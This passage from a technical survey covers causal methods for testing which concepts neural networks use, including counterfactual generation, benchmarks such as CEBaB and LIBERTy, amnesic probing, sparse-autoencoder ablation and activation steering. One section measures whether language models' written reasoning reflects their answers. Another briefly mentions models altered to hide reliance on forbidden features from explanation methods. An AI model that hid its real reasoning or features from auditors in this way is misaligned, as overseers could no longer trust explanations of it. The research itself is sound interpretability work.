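over many codes, where *f* is the classifier's output. The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real image *I*. The encoder finds a code *z*<sub>I</sub> for it, and the decoder produces a version with the concept label flipped. If the real image contains the concept, its effect is

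*f*(*I*) − *f*(*D*(*z*<sub>I</sub>, *l*, 0))

Only the encoder-decoder estimate can explain a network's output for a particular photograph. In one experiment, a network learned to classify faces as male or female from data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one photograph of a person with glasses, the network gave a probability of 0.88 for "woman". For the generated version without glasses, the probability was 0.40, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48.

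On COCO-Miniplaces, the team could compare both estimates with the exact effect:

| Object in bathrooms / showers | Exact effect | Decoder estimate | Encoder-decoder estimate | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

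The decoder estimate was never off by more than about 0.06, but the encoder-decoder estimate found at most half of the largest effect. It also did badly on the bars, once giving 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. Goyal and colleagues don't explain this, but the code may still contain traces of the concept, which would keep the decoder from fully removing the object when the label changes.

Both estimates came close to the exact effect on a dataset of coloured digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 had a typical colour and the team varied how closely the images kept to it. Because there were ten classes, they measured the effect as the average absolute change in the class probabilities. With the strongest correlation, the exact effect was 0.094, the decoder estimate 0.097 and the encoder-decoder estimate 0.099. Neither estimate was off by more than 0.005 at any correlation level. Estimates from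 a VAE with a convolutional encoder, a type designed for images, were 8 to 49% closer to the exact effect than those from a simpler VAE.

The hardest test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blonde hair as the concept. The team could not compute the exact effect of changing hair color in these photographs, so they approximated it with StarGAN, another image generator. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blonde hair, the estimated effect was 0.523 with StarGAN, 0.585 with the decoder and 0.513 with the encoder-decoder. Across all five datasets, the encoder-decoder estimate was within 0.01 of StarGAN's.

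This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team calculated both the StarGAN figure and the encoder-decoder estimate by comparing a real photograph with an edited one. Both generators also learned from photographs of real people, in which hair colour is correlated with other features, so both could introduce the same error.

### Two diagnostic tests

When the exact effect is unknown, an analyst can still check the generator on concepts whose effects are roughly known. Goyal and colleagues proposed two such tests and ran them on the coloured digits.

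In the first test, the concept is the class label itself. Changing a 3 into a 7 should greatly change an accurate classifier's output. The measured effect was 0.152, and the largest possible value is 0.2, because two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total and the measure divides that total by the number of classes, which is ten. A value near zero would have suggested that the generator couldn't draw the digits properly.

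The second test uses a concept that should have no effect. The team added a dummy concept to a random half of the images, regardless of the digit. The estimated effect was 0.003.

A generator that fails either test probably gives badly wrong estimates, but Goyal and colleagues stress that passing does not prove an estimate right. Suppose a generator adds a bicycle to many of the images in which we ask for a car. It can still draw every class well and so pass the first test. It can also pass the second, because the dummy concept is random and isn't correlated with any feature that the generator could add by mistake. A harder null test would use a marker that is correlated with other features in the generator's training data but is known not to affect the classifier's output.

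### When the generator has learned the correlation

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE is vulnerable to confounding, the problem CaCE was meant to avoid. Suppose a "doctor" classifier ignores a person's sex but responds to neckties, which raise its output by 0.5. If the men in the generator's training data often wear ties, the generator may add a tie when it changes an image of a woman into one of a man. If this happens in 40% of the images, the estimated effect of being male is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, although the true effect is 0.

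We can't tell from the team's experiments how large this error usually is. They built in a correlation between the concept and the class, and their VAE had a separate input for the class. A necktie would have its own input only if someone labeled it. Bjøru and colleagues make a similar point about StarGAN. If the only label is "young", the generator may learn to add grey hair whenever it makes someone older. Adding a "grey hair" label encourages the generator, during training, to change one without the other.

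VAEs tend to produce blurry images, and a classifier may respond to the blur. Newer diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce much sharper ones. But they also learn from collections of photographs, so their edits can still add a tie. The mistake may be harder to notice in a realistic image, since a man in a tie looks natural. Analysts should therefore measure the other concepts before and after each edit, for example with a separate classifier for ties, and discard pairs in which they changed.

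### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

With text, people can make the edits themselves. *CEBaB*, from 2022, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) was described positively, negatively or not at all, without changing anything else. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but keep the remark about the rude waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, each rated by five workers.

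The benchmark tests explanations of models that predict a review's star rating. For each pair of original and rewritten texts, the true effect is the change in the model's probabilities for the five ratings. The explanation method has to predict this change without seeing the rewritten text. Suppose the rewrite moves 0.6 of probability from five stars to two stars. A method that predicts a move of 0.3 gets the direction right but only half the size, so the benchmark scores direction and size separately as well as together.

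The simplest baseline looks for another real review that has the desired aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Here are some of the errors for BERT, a language model from 2018, where lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on concept labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Conditional difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
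| TCAV sensitivities | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Most of the published explanation methods failed to beat the matched review, and TCAV predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. However, the benchmark put TCAV at a disadvantage. TCAV had no information about whether the food was getting better or worse, so it made the same prediction for both changes, which have opposite effects. The CAV for "food" was also trained to separate reviews that mentioned food from reviews that didn't, so it represented whether a review discussed food, not whether the reviewer liked it. The result shows that these sensitivities can't stand in for causal effects, but a CAV trained on praise and complaints might have done better.

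### Counterfactuals from known equations

A crowdworker's rewrite is a guess at what the diner would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the guess with a process they fully specified. For each concept, they wrote an equation that calculates its value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then wrote a text that expressed all the values. The researchers also gave it a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template for the structure, to make the texts varied and realistic.

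One of the datasets consists of interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's department is

*D* = round(0.5*G* + 0.4*R* + 0.4 + ε)

where *G* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, *R* is a code for race, and ε is the noise. The result is a number from 0 to 3, with 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. Take a male nurse with *R* = 0, and suppose that ε is 0.7. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry.

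To make the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Keep all the noise values, the persona and the template from the original.
2. Set the concept to its new value, here *G* = 0.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with its random sampling turned off.

The sum for the department is now 1.1, so the female version of this nurse works in intensive care. Comparing the two versions therefore measures the total effect of gender, including the part that comes through the department. If GPT-4o sampled its words at random, the new text could tell a different story, and the comparison would mix the effect of gender with the effect of a different story.

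One of the other two datasets contains forum posts by patients, from which a model must diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The other contains personal statements by job applicants, which the model must grade. Together, the three datasets provide about 3,200 pairs. Human judges found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the personal statements, perhaps because GPT-4o tended to avoid writing about sensitive characteristics.

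### Which explanations came closest?

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small ones (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts and gave the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. They compared eight explanation methods and scored explanations of individual texts in two ways. The error distance is the average of the three errors from *CEBaB*. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability.

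| Method | Error distance (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
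| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

"Untrained" here means not trained on the task. The team tested erasure only on the patients' posts, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning.

Matching uses real texts instead of generating new ones. To estimate the effect of a nurse's gender, for example, it finds the three most similar interviews with nurses of the other gender and compares the model's outputs. The best version measured similarity using the activations of a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. This gave it an advantage when the explained model was also a DeBERTa network, and its error there was 0.16. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, barely lower than the 0.52 from matching by predicted concept probabilities.

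The eighth method, ConceptSHAP with CAVs, gives only a general ranking of concepts. Across the three datasets, it put 33% to 45% of concept pairs in the right order, which is worse than random ranking. The best matching method got 78% to 88% right.

Counterfactuals written by a language model did best on *CEBaB* in earlier work by Gat and colleagues (2023), but did worse than every kind of matching on *LIBERTy*. Toker and colleagues suggest that *CEBaB* favoured language models because they make small edits to a text, as crowdworkers do. This is plausible, but *LIBERTy* favours matching, because the matching methods drew on 500 texts from the same equations. The language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) was given none of these texts and couldn't have inferred that a female version of the nurse would work in intensive care. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it is bad at changing one concept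 and leaving the rest alone.

The prompt also mattered. The team used one that told Gemini which concepts to keep fixed and which might change as a result of the edit, and described it as the best of four. But in their comparison on the job applications, a prompt that just listed all the concepts had a slightly lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54).

### Are proprietary models less sensitive to race and gender?

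The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so the largest possible value is 2. According to the equations, the last column gives the concept's effect on the correct label.

| Concept | Qwen-2.5 (trained) | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Effect in the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications: race | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
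| Job applications: gender | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Job applications: age | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Job applications: certificates | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 | 0.599 |
| Nurses: race | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Nurses: gender | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Nurses: department | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are markedly less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4o was the only proprietary model tested, and it was more sensitive to the nurses' race than the equations implied. It also responded weakly to certificates, which no developer would want it to ignore. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama had been given the training data, so there was no reason to expect them to reproduce the invented effects. A better test would compare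 the same model before and after its safety training.

The figures for GPT-4o also don't show how it would treat real applicants, because the prompt instructed it to use demographic information as well as professional details. The equations let race and gender influence other concepts, such as education, so some of the 0.417 for race may come from the resulting changes in education.

### How likely is a change to be enough?

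Bjøru and colleagues also use equations to work out what else changes when a concept changes, but they apply them to photographs and calculate the probability of sufficiency, the chance that changing a concept is enough to change the prediction.

Their framework combines the classifier with an image generator and a causal model of the concepts. In one example, the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a woman as young. In the causal model, being older makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so the generator produces four older versions of her, one for each combination of grey hair and glasses. The classifier still labels the version with neither as young, but labels the other three as old. The probability of sufficiency is the combined probability of those three versions, which is 0.121 under the causal model. If the team had treated the concepts as independent, only her age would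 have changed and the probability of sufficiency would have been 0.

For everyone whom the classifier labelled young, the results were:

| Change | Probability that the label becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the person older | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

The figure for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, which could be a reason to check more closely for bias. But the generator drew grey hair poorly, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changed predictions.

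These probabilities can differ sharply from TCAV scores. For a classifier of attractiveness, arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for women, but adding them to images of women labelled unattractive changed only 3.4% of the predictions. Correlated features in the CAV may explain part of the gap. TCAV also counts any rise in the logit, however small, while sufficiency counts only changes of class. For example, a fall in the probability of "young" from 0.51 to 0.49 counts towards sufficiency, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 does not.

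The accuracy of the answers depends on the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues had a language model choose the direction of many of the arrows, and the resulting graph included an arrow from gender to smiling, which they admit is debatable. When the exact equations are unknown, they can calculate a range of values instead of a single one. For adding makeup to young women labelled unattractive, their chosen equations gave 0.410, and all equations compatible with the data and the arrows gave values between 0.401 and 0.442. The range doesn't account for mistakes in the arrows.

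The probability can also be undefined. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example from lending in which the required combination of gender, credit and loan decision never occurs, so there are no cases to calculate it from. A sufficient change may stop being sufficient if something else changes. Beckers (2022) calls this kind of sufficiency weak in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, because its definition lets all the other variables take their usual course.

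### Separating concepts without editing anything

Researchers often can't edit inputs reliably. For example, they can't produce a scan of the same brain with a different sex. ICON, a method by Rane and colleagues, needs only the existing scans, the network's activations and a label for each concept. It measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains and how much remains unexplained.

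ICON calculates the shares in two steps. First, partial least squares, a statistical method for two large sets of correlated variables, finds the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, removes them, and repeats the search on what is left. Second, ICON credits the variables within each combination one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. Each later variable gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones couldn't explain.

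In the earlier example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. If a single activation tracks only bicycles, cars alone could still explain 0.8² = 64% of its variance. ICON starts with "bicycle" because it has the larger weight. "Bicycle" explains all the variance, so "car" correctly gets 0%.

But this rule can also understate a real influence. Suppose the activation is 0.6 times "bicycle" plus 0.4 times "car", after scaling both to the same variance. The rule again puts "bicycle" first and credits it with all the variance the two share, so "bicycle" gets about 94% and "car" about 6%, although the network uses both. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms, so a low score is poor evidence that a network ignores a concept.

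ICON was tested on artificial images, for which the true shares could be calculated by intervening on the concepts. On a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong), its error was 0.22 at the layer before the output, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

The most convincing result on real data came from a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe pointed to several concepts, including sex, body mass index and drinking itself, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%. The original network had apparently learned little about drinking beyond its correlation with sex.

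A second network estimated people's age from their scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to actual age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The remainder could come from concepts missing from the list or from nonlinear effects, and ICON can't distinguish between the two. The probe ranked employment status and sex highly, but neither passed a test of whether the output depended on them once age and the other tested concepts were known.

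### What each method assumes

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edits | Control over how the images are made | The edit resembles the change we care about |
| Conditional VAE | Images with concept and class labels | The generator changes only the chosen concept |
| Human rewrites (*CEBaB*) | Many paid writers | Writers change one aspect and nothing else |
| Known equations (*LIBERTy*) | A full set of equations and a language model | The generated texts express the intended concepts |
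| Probability of sufficiency | A generator and a causal model | The arrows and equations are right, and the generator follows them |
| ICON | Labels for every relevant concept | Effects are linear, and the strongest concept deserves the shared credit |

Because ICON changes no inputs, Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests. An analyst could use it to choose a few suspicious concepts from a long list, then make careful pairs only for those.

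## Can changing the activations show that a concept is used?

Pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept are hard to make, so many researchers edit the activations instead. They run the network up to a chosen layer, remove or add a concept direction there, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output with the original. This requires a vector for the concept and access to the network, but no image generator or paid writers.

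### Removing and adding a direction

To remove the direction of a CAV *v* of length 1 from the activations *a*, we subtract the part of *a* that lies along it:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

Ablation removes the part of an activation vector *a* that lies along a concept vector *v*. For *a* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so we subtract 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6) and get (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with *v* is 0. If the logit equals the first activation, it falls from 2 to 0.8.

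Steering instead adds a multiple of the vector, *a*′ = *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the activations away from the concept.

When the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, ablation lowers it by

(*a* · *v*) × (∇*h* · *v*)

The first factor is this input's component along the concept direction *v*, and the second is the conceptual sensitivity. In the example, they are 2 and 0.6, which gives the drop of 1.2. Unlike a TCAV score, the effect of ablation includes the first factor, so an input with no component along *v* doesn't change under ablation, however sensitive the logit is.

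### A direction is not a property

Ablation and CaCE can give different results, since ablation tests whether the output depends on a direction in one layer, while CaCE measures whether it depends on a property of the world, such as the colour of a bar.

For the network whose output did not depend on the colour of bars, confounded examples gave a CAV for "red" of (1.6, 2). Scaling this vector to length 1 and ablating it changes the activations of a red horizontal bar from (1, 1) to about (0.12, −0.10). The logit for "horizontal", which is the first activation, falls from 1 to 0.12, so the output depends on the vector. It does not depend on redness, because repainting the bar green would leave the logit at 1.

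Ablation can also leave the logit unchanged when the network does use the concept. Suppose a layer records stripes twice, in *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>3</sub>, and the zebra logit is the larger of the two. If both are 1, ablating *a*<sub>2</sub> leaves the logit at 1 because *a*<sub>3</sub> is still 1. Painting out the stripes sets both to 0, so the logit drops to 0.

Which effect matters depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether a model treats men and women differently needs to measure the effect of the property, while a developer planning to repair a model by editing one of its layers needs to measure the effect of the direction.

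### Readable but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. For each of six properties, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations BERT uses to predict a word. They then projected out the directions the classifier used and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the classifier's accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than that of always guessing the most common label.

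Before any removal, BERT gave the right word about 94% of the time. This rate is high because the input sentence included the word. The last column shows the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
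| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing the boundary information from the activations did not lower BERT's accuracy, which suggests that its final step does not use that information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, although six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

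The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer and to words BERT could see. When BERT could not see the word, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing them from some middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries earlier in its calculation.

For parts of speech, the kind of mistake BERT makes is more convincing evidence than the drop in accuracy. Elazar and colleagues looked at about 12,700 hidden determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of them before the removal and for 3,982 after it, in one case replacing "and" with "rotate". General damage to the activations could also lower accuracy, but it would be less likely to cause so many errors of the expected kind.

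### How much else did the removal take?

To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to project out 738 of the 768 dimensions, which almost certainly removed other information too. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with two methods that alter the activations less. Mean projection removes one pattern CAV per class, which contrasts that class with all the others. LEACE is a more complex projection that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property.

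Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Repeated classifiers | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

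With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three tests, so the drops in those two tests are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in every test. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the method. When grammatical relations are removed, it is 85 percentage points with repeated classifiers, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

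The team did not retest phrase boundaries, but this objection applies less to the earlier result because removing too much should lower accuracy and accuracy did not fall.

Removing an equal number of random directions is also a fairly weak control. On average, 41 random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for only about 5% of the variance in the activations, while directions that separate the classes may account for much more. A stricter control would remove random directions that account for as much variance as the concept directions.

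In a second control, researchers give the network the correct labels for the removed property and train its final step to use them. With the labels for grammatical relations, accuracy rose to 87% after repeated removal and 97% after mean projection. The 87% figure suggests that repeated removal had also removed something the labels couldn't replace. Elazar and colleagues point out that the labels may also compensate for other losses, which weakens full recovery as evidence that a method removed only the intended property.

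### When zero does not mean absent

Kumar and Ahuja avoid deletion tests. They object that setting a concept to zero may not delete it and may disturb other concepts, and that the edited activations may be unlike any the network normally receives.

To see the problem with zero, suppose that *a* · *v* is about 5 for plain images and 9 for striped ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which is further from a plain image than a striped image is. A better edit inserts a value *m* taken from a real plain image:

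*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v* + *mv*

With *m* = 1, the activations (2, 1) from the first example become (1.4, 0.2) instead of (0.8, −0.6).

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a property with changing it to its opposite. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The correct verb depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and not on "keys". After each edit, separately trained probes measured two things on a scale from 0 to 1: how fully the edit had changed the subject's number, and how well it had preserved the number of the other noun. The team combined the two in a reliability score, their harmonic mean:

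reliability = 2 × change × preservation / (change + preservation)

In BERT's last layer, the repeated-classifier method scored 0.33 for change and 0.78 for preservation, so its reliability was 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries. It scored 1.00 for change and 0.72 for preservation, so its reliability was 0.83. In the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, edits based on nonlinear probes were more reliable than AlterRep.

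Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it has no counterpart in real text. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. A perfect removal should make the probe rate singular and plural as equally likely, but the probe wasn't trained on such activations and may give an arbitrary answer. Removal's low score could therefore reflect the probe's failure as well as the edit's. Either way, changing a property to its opposite is easier to check than removing it.

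Even if the value along *v* comes from a real image, its combination with the other activations may not occur in any image. Kumar and Ahuja warn that networks can behave unpredictably on such combinations, and that people can exploit this. An earlier team studying explanations that highlight parts of an input changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide that it relied on features it should not have used. Kumar and Ahuja argue that edited activations carry the same risk, though they did not test this.

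I think rejecting all deletion tests goes too far. An analyst can measure how far the edited activations are from real ones, and repeat the test by replacing the activations with values from several real inputs. A result that holds across these replacements deserves more confidence than one from only setting the activations to zero.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Another problem with projection is that removing one concept also removes part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose the activations contain 2 units of one concept along (1, 0) and 1 unit of another along (0.6, 0.8), which add up to (2.6, 0.8). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), so the second concept loses its 0.6 component along (1, 0). If we knew how much of each concept was present, we could subtract only the 2 units of the first and keep (0.6, 0.8).

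A sparse autoencoder estimates these amounts. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, usually in a language model. It first computes a long list of feature values *z* from the activations *a*, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights and constants. There are typically far more features than activations, but the design or training of the autoencoder keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. One common way to do this is to minimise

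‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |*z*<sub>i</sub>|

where the second term penalises active features. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction, so a single autoencoder can propose thousands of concepts without any labelled examples. A language model often names the features by reading the texts that activate them most.

To ablate feature *i* of an autoencoder, researchers subtract the feature's value times its direction from the activations. If the output changes, then the output depends on that contribution at that layer and for those inputs, but the feature's name may still be wrong. A good description predicts which texts activate the feature, but Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. A change in the output also doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the network's own units, since other sets of features can reconstruct the activations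 equally well.

### Does a model's written reasoning share concepts with its answer?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect how they reached the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for a connection between the written reasoning and the answer. They had each model answer a question directly, and then again after writing out its reasoning. They used one sparse autoencoder per layer to find the features that were active at the answer position in both runs. They then subtracted these features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

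The team tested five models on four sets of questions, using only questions where both runs gave the same answer. The table shows the average fall in probability for logic puzzles (LogiQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). In the control, the team removed random features active only in the direct run, aiming to change the activations by the same total amount.

| Model | LogiQA: shared | LogiQA: control | GSM8K: shared | GSM8K: control |
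|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.066 |

The shared features had the larger effect every time, but the control was weaker for some models. On LogiQA, Llama had about 13 shared features on average and only about 4 that were active in the direct run alone. The control therefore used fewer features, and they may often have been smaller too.

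For another comparison, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of features but chose those with the largest values. The probability on LogiQA fell by 0.678 for Qwen3-8B and 0.156 for Llama, slightly more than when they removed the shared features. They took this to suggest that shared features have nearly as strong an effect as the largest ones. However, many of the shared features may be the largest ones, in which case their size could explain the effect.

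The reverse test kept only the shared features and discarded everything else in the activations. On the three sets of multiple-choice questions, this restored about 105% of the original answer probability on average, compared with 45% for an equal number of random features from the direct run. For Llama on LogiQA, though, the random features restored 92%, so the shared features had little advantage over them.

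Counting the concepts shared by the two runs can't replace ablating them, because overlap poorly predicted the effect. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average fall in probability.

Wang and colleagues treat a large fall as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. A feature for the topic of the question would probably be active in both runs, even if the written argument had nothing to do with the answer. When the team left out features that were active for more than 90% of questions, the effect on LogiQA stayed the same for both Qwen models but fell by 70% for Llama. Much of the effect for Llama may therefore have come from features that are active for multiple-choice questions in general.

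### Steering and the choice of output

A network can respond strongly to a direction that it never normally uses. Suppose the zebra logit is *a*<sub>1</sub> + 5*a*<sub>3</sub>, and *a*<sub>3</sub> is 0 for every real image. Adding 1 to *a*<sub>3</sub> raises the logit by 5, but ablating *a*<sub>3</sub> has no effect because it is already 0. An analyst who steers along a direction should therefore also ablate it on ordinary inputs.

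The result also depends on what the analyst measures. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, studied VideoMAE, a network that learns from videos by filling in hidden parts. Some of the test videos showed impossible events, such as an object that disappears behind a screen and reappears somewhere else. A linear probe at layer 5 classified videos as possible or impossible with 70.1% accuracy, and Alam used its weights as a CAV. Adding 5 times the CAV raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0.

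Alam concludes that the model's physical reasoning can be steered. But the probability came from the layer-5 probe, not from an output of VideoMAE. If the probe has weights *w* and constant *b*, and the CAV is *v* = *w*/‖*w*‖, then

*w* · (*a* + α*v*) + *b* = (*w* · *a* + *b*) + α‖*w*‖

Adding the CAV at layer 5 must therefore raise the probe's total, whether or not VideoMAE uses the direction. The same would happen with a probe trained on random labels.

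Alam also added the vector at each layer separately. This changed the probe's answers at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, which Alam takes as evidence that the physics representation is in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, so changes at later layers can't affect it. The effects from layers 0 to 4 are more informative because they had to persist through the layers in between, though they need a comparison with random vectors of the same length. A test of whether VideoMAE uses the direction would measure how adding the vector changes the way the model fills in the hidden parts of a video. Alam didn't decode the steered activations into video and leaves that to future work.

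### The vectors that drive behaviour

Even a vector that affects the output may not represent the concept consistently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how language models learn a relation from examples in a prompt. For instance, a model given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" should continue with "dirty". They tested seven such relations in four models, using English prompts, prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

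They looked for the relations in attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, and ranked the heads in two ways:

- By causal effect. They spoiled the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small"), replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
- By stability. They checked whether a head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

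None of the top five heads by causal effect was among the top five by stability in any model, and the top twenties shared at most four heads. The team calls the summed outputs of the top causal heads a function vector and those of the top stable heads a concept vector. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

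To compare the vectors, the team wrote prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation. For "salty", one model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The team then added a vector for "opposite". The table shows which continuation gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
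|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | start of a French word for "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors had strong effects but mixed the relation with the format of the prompts. The concept vectors represented the relation more consistently but worked only when the prompt already contained examples of it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the stable heads may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Their ranking favoured heads that represent all seven relations, so it may have missed stable heads that specialise in one relation and also strongly affect the answer.

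A CAV that is consistent across many kinds of input matches the concept's name better, but the network may rely on it less. A CAV chosen for its effect on the output may represent the concept in only one format.

### Stating what the experiment estimates

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers first name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and then report which edits they made and which other explanations would fit the same results. For ablation or steering, the estimand is the average change in the output over a stated set of inputs.

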